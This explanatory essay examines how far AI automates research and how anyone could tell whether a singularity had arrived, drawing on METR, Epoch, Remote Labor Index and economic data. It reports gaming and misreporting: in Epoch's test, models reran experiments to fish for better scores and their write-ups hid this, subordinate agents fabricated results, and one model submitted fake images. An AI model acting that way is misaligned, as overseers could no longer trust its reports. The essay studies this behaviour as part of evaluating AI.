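### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 10 days' worth takes as long as before, so the project runs 10 times faster. If AI does 99 days' worth instantly, one day is left and the project runs 100 times faster. In general, if AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, then

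speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967. When AI's part is instantaneous, *p*/*s* is zero and the speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of the work AI takes over | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
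| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI does its share of the work instantly, automating the first 90% of a project speeds it up tenfold. Automating the next 9% speeds it up another tenfold, and so does automating the next 0.9%. Saving one day speeds up a 100-day project by only 1%, but it doubles the speed of a project that automation has already cut to two days. The last few percent matter much less if AI is only 10 times as fast as people, because AI's own work then takes up most of the remaining time.

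If AI takes over 90% of what researchers used to do, the remaining 10% becomes their whole job. Help Net Security notes that hard-to-automate tasks make up a growing share of researchers' workloads and could limit progress.

Under this definition, the step from 99% to 100% automation is different in kind from earlier steps. At 99%, research runs 100 times faster as long as people do their part. If that part is essential, research would stop without them. A field at 99% can therefore depend on people as much as a field at 50%, even though it moves 50 times faster.

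The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, but cheap AI labour can change the mix. Thomas Kwa of METR examined what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output implies about how much faster its researchers work. If researchers spent half their time coding and every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, they could only double their code output, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means that they now write far more code for each hour of other work. A participant in the same discussion suggests that developers may be testing many more product ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before. In that case, research would have sped up by much less than eightfold. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

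### Steps that intelligence alone doesn't shorten

Some steps take the same time whether people or AI run them. Finding out whether a cancer drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years. Concrete has to harden, and a new variety of wheat has to grow through a season. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 5 years of laboratory work and 7 of clinical trials. If AI made the laboratory work instant, development would still take 7 years, so it would be only 1.7 times as fast.

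Such steps limit the pace of progress, as generation time does in an intelligence explosion, but they don't prevent automation. A trial that machines design, run and analyse meets the automation condition even if it takes as long as one that people run, provided that the patients don't count as researchers. Long delays are also compatible with exponential growth. If each generation of a treatment takes five years to test and is twice as effective as the last, effectiveness grows by about 15% a year.

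The delay matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because independent experiments can run side by side. Running ten times as many five-year trials would give ten times as many results a year, once the first five years had passed. But it would also require ten times as many patients, and there may not be that many if the disease is rare.

Optimists reply that simulation and robotics could shorten or replace many physical steps. Even if trials took just as long, a simulation that screened out bad drugs beforehand could raise the success rate from one drug in ten to one in two, so the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Robots could run laboratories overnight and build factories faster than human crews. Researchers can also replace a slow measurement with a quick one, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives,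 though the quick measurement is sometimes misleading.

The reply is strongest where people already understand the underlying science and have plenty of data. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories came to rely on computer simulations, which they could check against records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Scientists understand the human body less well than they understand nuclear weapons, and a simulation of a new kind of drug would itself have to be checked against trials.

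Robotics also matters to the definition because laboratory research depends on people as long as technicians prepare samples by hand, no matter how good the AI planning the research is. It is less clear whether a builder who puts up a laboratory is also doing "human research work", and anyone applying the definition would have to decide.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research is the domain closest to meeting the automation condition, partly because most of its experiments run on computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how far this automation has got. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

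According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny, either because Anthropic's earlier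 scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some staff put the speed-up as high as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had not thought about them for long.

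METR's figures measure speed-up, and the formula shows why they can't establish independence. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast. At least three situations would produce that number:

- AI does 40% of the work instantly, and people do the other 60% at their old pace.
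- People still take part in every task, but AI helps them finish each one 1.7 times as fast.
- AI does everything, and works 1.7 times as fast as the people it replaced.

Research would continue without people only in the last case. METR also found that AI systems at Anthropic had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task independently, which is evidence against that case.

Progress could speed up substantially before AI can work alone. In May, METR (2026) objected that the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked this possibility. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

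The acceleration may well continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work.

### Can AI invent a training method?

A more direct test of independence is to give AI a research project and leave it alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of this kind. Epoch chose a recent paper in which human researchers introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that improved on the same strong starting point the researchers had used.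 Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeated runs. After adjusting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied methods it already had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

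Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models got stuck, they reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's reasoning described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

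If people have to check every result, the checking counts as human work in the formula. If checking takes 5% of the effort the research used to take, research can't run more than 20 times as fast as before, even if AI does everything else instantly.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, so they could have rebuilt the technique from it. Astra scored highest of all the models by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck.

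This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better on it than models would have a year ago. Anthropic may also be able to do more internally than Fable 5's failure suggests, because it deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Open-ended research

Inventing a training method is still a search for a higher score. Much research has no score, and someone has to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do this kind of research, using "shadow evaluations". It took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when data differ from what a model was trained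 on. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

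The agents lacked judgment. Both started with ideas that resembled the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too soon. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after 5 hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual data, failed, and argued that no detector of that kind could work. The reviewer called this argument "a huge leap".

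Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

The agents had therefore automated nearly all of the tasks, and probably nearly all of the hours of work, without answering either question. A human supervisor might need only a few hours to do the missing part. If a supervisor had told the agents on the second day to use better data, they might have achieved much more. AI can therefore greatly speed up researchers even when it fails to do the research on its own.

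The agents were more honest than those in Epoch's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and although subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, the lead agent caught every case. Epoch's models had a score to beat, which may have led them to inflate their own.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the work. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, except that this agent spent too quickly and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The bigger uncertainty is whether this kind of research matters for building better AI. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended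 questions and how much consists of improving a known score, which AI already does very well.

### Paid work outside research

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can finish a whole job in other kinds of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. 新智元's Chinese-language article *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes how it works. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

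The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Part of that rise came from adding a second agent that reviewed the first one's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The index comes closer to measuring independence than a task count does, because nobody helps the AI between the client's brief and the finished work. But a client who hands over all 240 projects doesn't know in advance which ones will pass. If people redo every failed project, and those projects take them as long as the average one, a pass rate of 41.3% means the whole set gets done 1.7 times as fast as before. If checking every project takes 5% of the original time, the figure falls to about 1.6.

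AI can't yet take over the checking. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, the judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average in October. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

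## Could anyone observe that the definition had been met?

One stagnant domain is enough to refute the claim that progress never stagnates in any domain, but no finite set of measurements can confirm it. Someone may open a new field next year that makes no progress, and a field advancing today may stop a century from now.

How much observers can settle depends on how precisely someone has stated the growth and stagnation conditions beforehand.

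| Version | Can data refute it? | Can data confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every domain stays above some positive floor forever, but nobody says what the floor is | Only if a domain stops completely | No |
| Every domain grows by at least 1% a year forever | Yes | No |
| Every domain on a fixed list grows by at least 1% a year for ten years | Yes | Yes, after ten years |
| Within ten years, every domain on a fixed list makes a century's worth of progress or nearly reaches a known limit | Yes, after ten years | Yes, perhaps sooner |

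If nobody states the floor, a defender can answer any slow year by choosing a lower floor. If the definition instead sets a target of a century's progress in ten years, observers can confirm that it has been met as soon as the last domain gets there. They usually can't rule it out until the decade is over, because a slow domain might still catch up in the final year. In every version, it is hard to check whether research would continue without people.

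Sampling does little to show that every domain is progressing. Suppose someone randomly picks 100 of the 1,757 technologies in the patent study by Singh and colleagues, measures them properly and finds all 100 growing. They can then be 95% confident that no more than about 50 of the 1,757 are stagnant. A sample could therefore confirm a definition that required progress in a stated share of domains, such as 97%, instead of in every one.

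Measurement error also makes refutation harder in practice than in logic. Suppose each reading may be up to 5% too high or too low. A field that stands still for ten years could appear to grow by 10.5%, as much as a field that really grows by 1% a year. Two readings would have to be about 20 years apart to distinguish those fields in every case.

Tracking a long list of technologies makes false alarms almost certain. If all 1,757 technologies improved by 2% in one year, and every error within the 5% range were equally likely, about a third would appear to have got worse. An observer who declared the definition refuted at the first sign of stagnation would therefore be wrong almost immediately. A sound refutation needs repeated measurements of the same field and evidence that the field isn't finished.

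### Early data fit several curves

Errors also hide the shape of growth. The table compares an exponential, *e*<sup>0.1*t*</sup>, with a hyperbola, 10/(10 − *t*). Both start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, compounded continuously, but the hyperbola reaches infinity in year 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | How far the hyperbola is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2% |
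| 3 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 21% |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 66% |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 307% |

With errors of up to 5%, a reading in year 2 could be from 1.16 to 1.28 for the exponential and from 1.19 to 1.31 for the hyperbola. The two ranges overlap until shortly before year 4.

Four years is optimistic because it assumes that the observer knows both curves in advance and only has to choose between them. Someone who doesn't know the starting growth rate can fit a faster exponential to the same readings. An exponential that starts at 0.95 and grows by 16% a year stays within 5% of the hyperbola for five and a half years. By year 9 nobody could confuse the two, but the hyperbola would be only a year from infinity, and some limit would probably have interrupted it already.

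The all-domains definition accepts both of these curves, so its users have more reason to worry about curves that are too slow. A straight line that adds 0.1 a year is indistinguishable from the exponential for five years. An S-curve that starts at the same growth rate and levels off at 100 is indistinguishable from the exponential for about 26 years, during which both grow more than 12-fold. Someone watching such a field would see no clear sign before then that it was going to stagnate.

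### What measurements can say about an explosion

Perfect measurements wouldn't solve this problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why, using the continuous model of AI that improves AI. The time until capability becomes infinite is the sum of the times that each small gain takes, from the present level to infinity. If the total is finite, there is a finite-time singularity. But measurements cover only part of that range, and growth can later speed up or slow down enough to change whether the total is finite.

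Toby Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. Rising growth rates are not enough to confirm one. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability follows *e*<sup>0.05*t*²</sup>, with *t* in months, which is finite at every date, unlike a hyperbola.

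Falling doubling times can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, each turn of the loop took a year and raised capability from *A* to *A* + *A*<sup>2</sup>, giving 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to about 8, 4 and 2 months in the next three, and keeps falling towards zero. Capability still never becomes infinite, because every turn takes a year. An observer would have to track the generation time to know that.

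Ord counts it as limited evidence for an explosion if improvements bring more than proportional increases in research speed, and as limited evidence against one if they bring less. He also recommends looking at how those returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far developers can shorten the generation time. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

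Generation time is a good choice because people can reason about its minimum from engineering, such as how long it takes to complete a training run or build a chip factory. The returns are much harder to determine near the threshold, where tiny differences decide whether the process fades or becomes explosive. The plausible range of Tadepalli's estimate for AI efficiency includes both outcomes.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives a more hopeful answer. It derives a growth threshold that it says people could estimate from data on chip factories, power supply and supply chains. These data are useful because the stock of computers can't grow faster for long than factories and power stations allow. But the framework defines some of the quantities in its threshold by their behaviour as time goes to infinity. Estimating them from a few years of data requires the disputed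 assumption that recent trends will continue.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Few forecasts of a singularity have had a precise enough formula and date for anyone to check them. The 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had both. They reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and therefore grow faster. In their fitted equation, doubling the population almost exactly doubles its growth rate. The solution, in billions of people, is

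*N* = 179 / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

where *t* is the year. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. They also calculated how well earlier rulers could have used the equation. Charlemagne could have predicted the date of infinity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The narrowing range looked like a sign that the forecast was becoming reliable.

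For decades, it passed its tests. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist who has collected the literature on the forecast, lists a 1975 article in *Science* called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and one of his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1994, about halfway between the paper and its doomsday, population was still ahead of the equation, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

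| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The fit failed because the growth rate stopped rising with population. It peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, as people in one country after another chose to have fewer children. The equation had it rising instead, to 2.1% by 1980 and 2.5% by 1987. The actual growth rate fell below the predicted rate in about the mid-1970s, two decades before population fell below its predicted level. The people who found population "ahead of schedule" in 1987 were comparing levels, and the level was ahead only because of faster growth in the past. Comparing growth rates would have shown them that the forecast was already failing.

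The paper calculated its margin of error of five and a half years on the assumption that the curve had the right shape. *End of the world in 2026?*, which has an interactive version of the model, shows that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99. The same history is therefore consistent with dates more than 70 years apart, or with no date at all. Anyone who now fits a hyperbola to AI progress has far fewer than 2,000 years of data.

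### Nordhaus's six economic tests

Economists can look for the side effects of a singularity in national statistics instead of extrapolating one curve. William Nordhaus did this in a 2021 paper that defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. Robin Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation from the paper. In the simulation, the number of workers is constant, information technology becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between information technology and labour is 1.25. Economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant, because the fast-improving part of the economy slowly replaces the rest.

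Nordhaus derived six tests from this kind of model, using data that ended in the early to mid-2010s:

1. Capital should be a good substitute for labour, with an elasticity above 1. If it is below 1, workers remain a bottleneck however cheap machines become. The evidence was ambiguous.
2. Productivity growth should accelerate. It had not.
3. Capital's share of income should rise as machines take over work from people. It was rising, but so slowly that the singularity would be about 100 years away, give or take 20.
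4. The value of capital should rise faster and faster relative to output, as people build more and more machines. It was not doing so.
5. Computers, software and other information capital should make up a growing share of all capital. They did, but extrapolating this trend also put the singularity more than a century away.
6. Productivity growth should rise in industries outside information technology, even if official statistics miss it inside. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that nobody had a good way to measure what was happening in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that if computers were secretly improving much faster than the statistics showed, the businesses that used them would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. He found no broad increase of this kind up to 2014.

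Hanson counts four of the six predictions as rejected, though Nordhaus, in his summary, calls the substitution result, one of those four, ambiguous. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month, keeping the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. The lab dropped the tests of substitution and hidden productivity because regular, consistent estimates are hard to get. It dropped the fourth test, the ratio of capital to output, because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. The ratio might rise at first, as capital accumulates before it raises output much, and fall later as each machine produces more. A falling ratio could therefore be evidence against a singularity or a sign that one was well advanced.

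The lab added new indicators, such as interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer soon and so see less reason to save. Its results for 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence of explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share of spending along the whole supply chain, for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry; energy consumption |
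| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research capital's share of business assets |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", though half of its 12 indicators gave at least mild evidence. The lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate what each indicator would have done if its trend had gone flat in 2010. An indicator gives mild evidence if its current value would rank in the top 20% of these simulations, and strong evidence if it would rank in the top 5%. If every trend really had gone flat, two or three of the 12 indicators would still give at least mild evidence by chance.

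Six is more than that, but both strong indicators continue upward trends that began long before modern AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence, so the ratings don't show that anything has changed recently. Some ratings also depend on small movements. An earlier version of the lab's tracker rated interest rates as neutral and the July version rates them as mild, though both describe them in the same words.

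Even a clear rise in productivity would be hard to attribute to AI. In the United States, output grew nearly as fast in the years up to 2025 as it had between 2013 and 2019, while growth in hours worked was about 1.3 percentage points a year lower. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that this can happen without any new technology, when firms shed surplus hours after a downturn.

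Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI is already making a large contribution. He points to information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter even though employment fell. He accepts that earlier job cuts probably reversed overhiring during the pandemic, but says the cuts have continued while the industry booms. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the effects on productivity across the whole economy still appear small. They think the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. Both views could be right, since Brown's evidence comes from the industry where AI is likely to matter first.

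Nordhaus's tests could not settle whether the all-domains definition had been met. Automated progress that kept economic growth steady at 2% a year would meet the definition without showing up in these statistics, and growth of 20% a year could come from a few enormous industries while others stagnated. He designed the tests to detect an economic explosion, and they are much better suited to that.

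### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. METR found in its November 2026 assessment that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The index is good at showing whether progress has sped up or slowed down on its own scale, but it can't show whether progress is exponential. Like a chess rating, an index score has no true zero, so a score of 110 doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable than one that scores 100. A straight line on the index could represent exponential growth in some more fundamental quantity, and a steeper line could represent faster exponential growth or the start of a different kind of growth.

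The index is even weaker evidence about "every domain". A model can raise its score through mathematics and coding without getting better at, for example, understanding video. The index also measures what AI can do, whereas the definition concerns what research achieves. A model might answer every exam question about battery chemistry without anyone building a better battery, because someone still has to run the experiments and set up the factory.

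A long plateau in the index would be more informative than a rise. If the tests still had room for improvement, a plateau would suggest that AI capability, itself one of the domains, had stagnated. The most useful single number for the definition as a whole would be the growth rate of the slowest domain, which can't be worked out from an average. Measuring it over several years would reduce false alarms.

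### Capability per unit of compute

Altman had said that the singularity had begun, and Hassabis that we were in its foothills. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* objected that neither had named a threshold for deciding whether it had begun. The article proposed its own test, that capability per unit of compute should climb steeply in an intelligence explosion. It concluded that AI fails this test because OpenAI's figures show the cost of a unit of capability rising.

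OpenAI's spending on running its models rose fourfold in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, so the cost behind each dollar of revenue rose from 60 to 67 cents. If running the models accounted for all of that cost, revenue must have grown about 3.6-fold, and most of the extra spending went on serving more business. Neither figure is for a fixed level of capability, so they don't show that any particular task became more expensive. A company can spend four times as much because it has more customers, or because its customers set the models longer tasks, while the cost of any particular task falls.

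Roodman and Bye held capability fixed and found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 13 each year. The article contains a hint of this decline. The firm Aikido Security tested 13 models on 26 known software vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 got the top score by finding 23. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, matched that score for less money per run, though it had three attempts.

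The proposed test would still be useful with some changes. An index score has no true zero, so dividing it by the amount of compute makes no sense. A better measure is how much computation the most efficient model needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Counting computation instead of dollars would remove the effects of discounts, profit margins and cheaper chips.

A steep fall in that amount wouldn't be enough to show an explosion. Efficiency was already improving quickly when people did nearly all the research, and a constant rate of improvement, however high, produces only exponential growth. A feedback loop would show up as a rate that kept rising as AI took over more of the work. Even then, the explosion might be hard to recognise, because AI's contribution could be going into new abilities that no earlier model had. The test would completely miss an explosion that came from building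 far more computers without using them more efficiently.

### Inside and outside the speed-up

All these tests assume an observer whose own pace of life stays the same. Hutter imagines a case where it doesn't, in which a society of software minds lives in a virtual world run on ever faster computers. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants can't notice any change, because their thoughts, conversations and clocks all keep the same pace relative to one another.

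The computers' inhabitants would notice the speedup only if they could observe the physical world, which would seem to slow down. If the computers sped up hyperbolically, the inhabitants could live through an infinite future in a finite amount of outside time, and they would see the universe outside gradually come to a halt. Hutter notes that this is the reverse of falling into a black hole, where the traveller reaches the centre in finite time by their own clock but seems to a distant observer to take forever to disappear.

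People outside would see an explosion at first, but not for long. Hutter expects them to record what the software minds do and study it in slow motion, falling further behind as they do. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to measure anything but crude physical properties. The minds' messages might also look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information has no visible pattern. If the society expanded by turning matter into computers, the people outside might not survive to watch. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable to both participants and outsiders, and asks whether one would then have happened at all.

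Under the all-domains definition, the two groups disagree partly because they measure time in different years. Suppose everything in the virtual world runs 100 times as fast as outside, and a field there improves by 2% in each of the inhabitants' years. It then improves about sevenfold in one of our years. If the floor is 5% a year, the field is stagnant by the inhabitants' clocks but far above the floor by ours.

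Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures, and a perfectly uniform speed-up is the least realistic part of them. Automated researchers would think faster, but patients would respond to treatment, crops would grow and concrete would set at the same pace as before. The researchers would notice the difference, but to them it might look like a slowdown. To a mind running at 100 times human speed, a five-year drug trial would seem to last 500 years. If medicine made a century's worth of progress in a decade, improving by about 22% a calendar year, it would advance by only 0.2% in each year that mind experienced.
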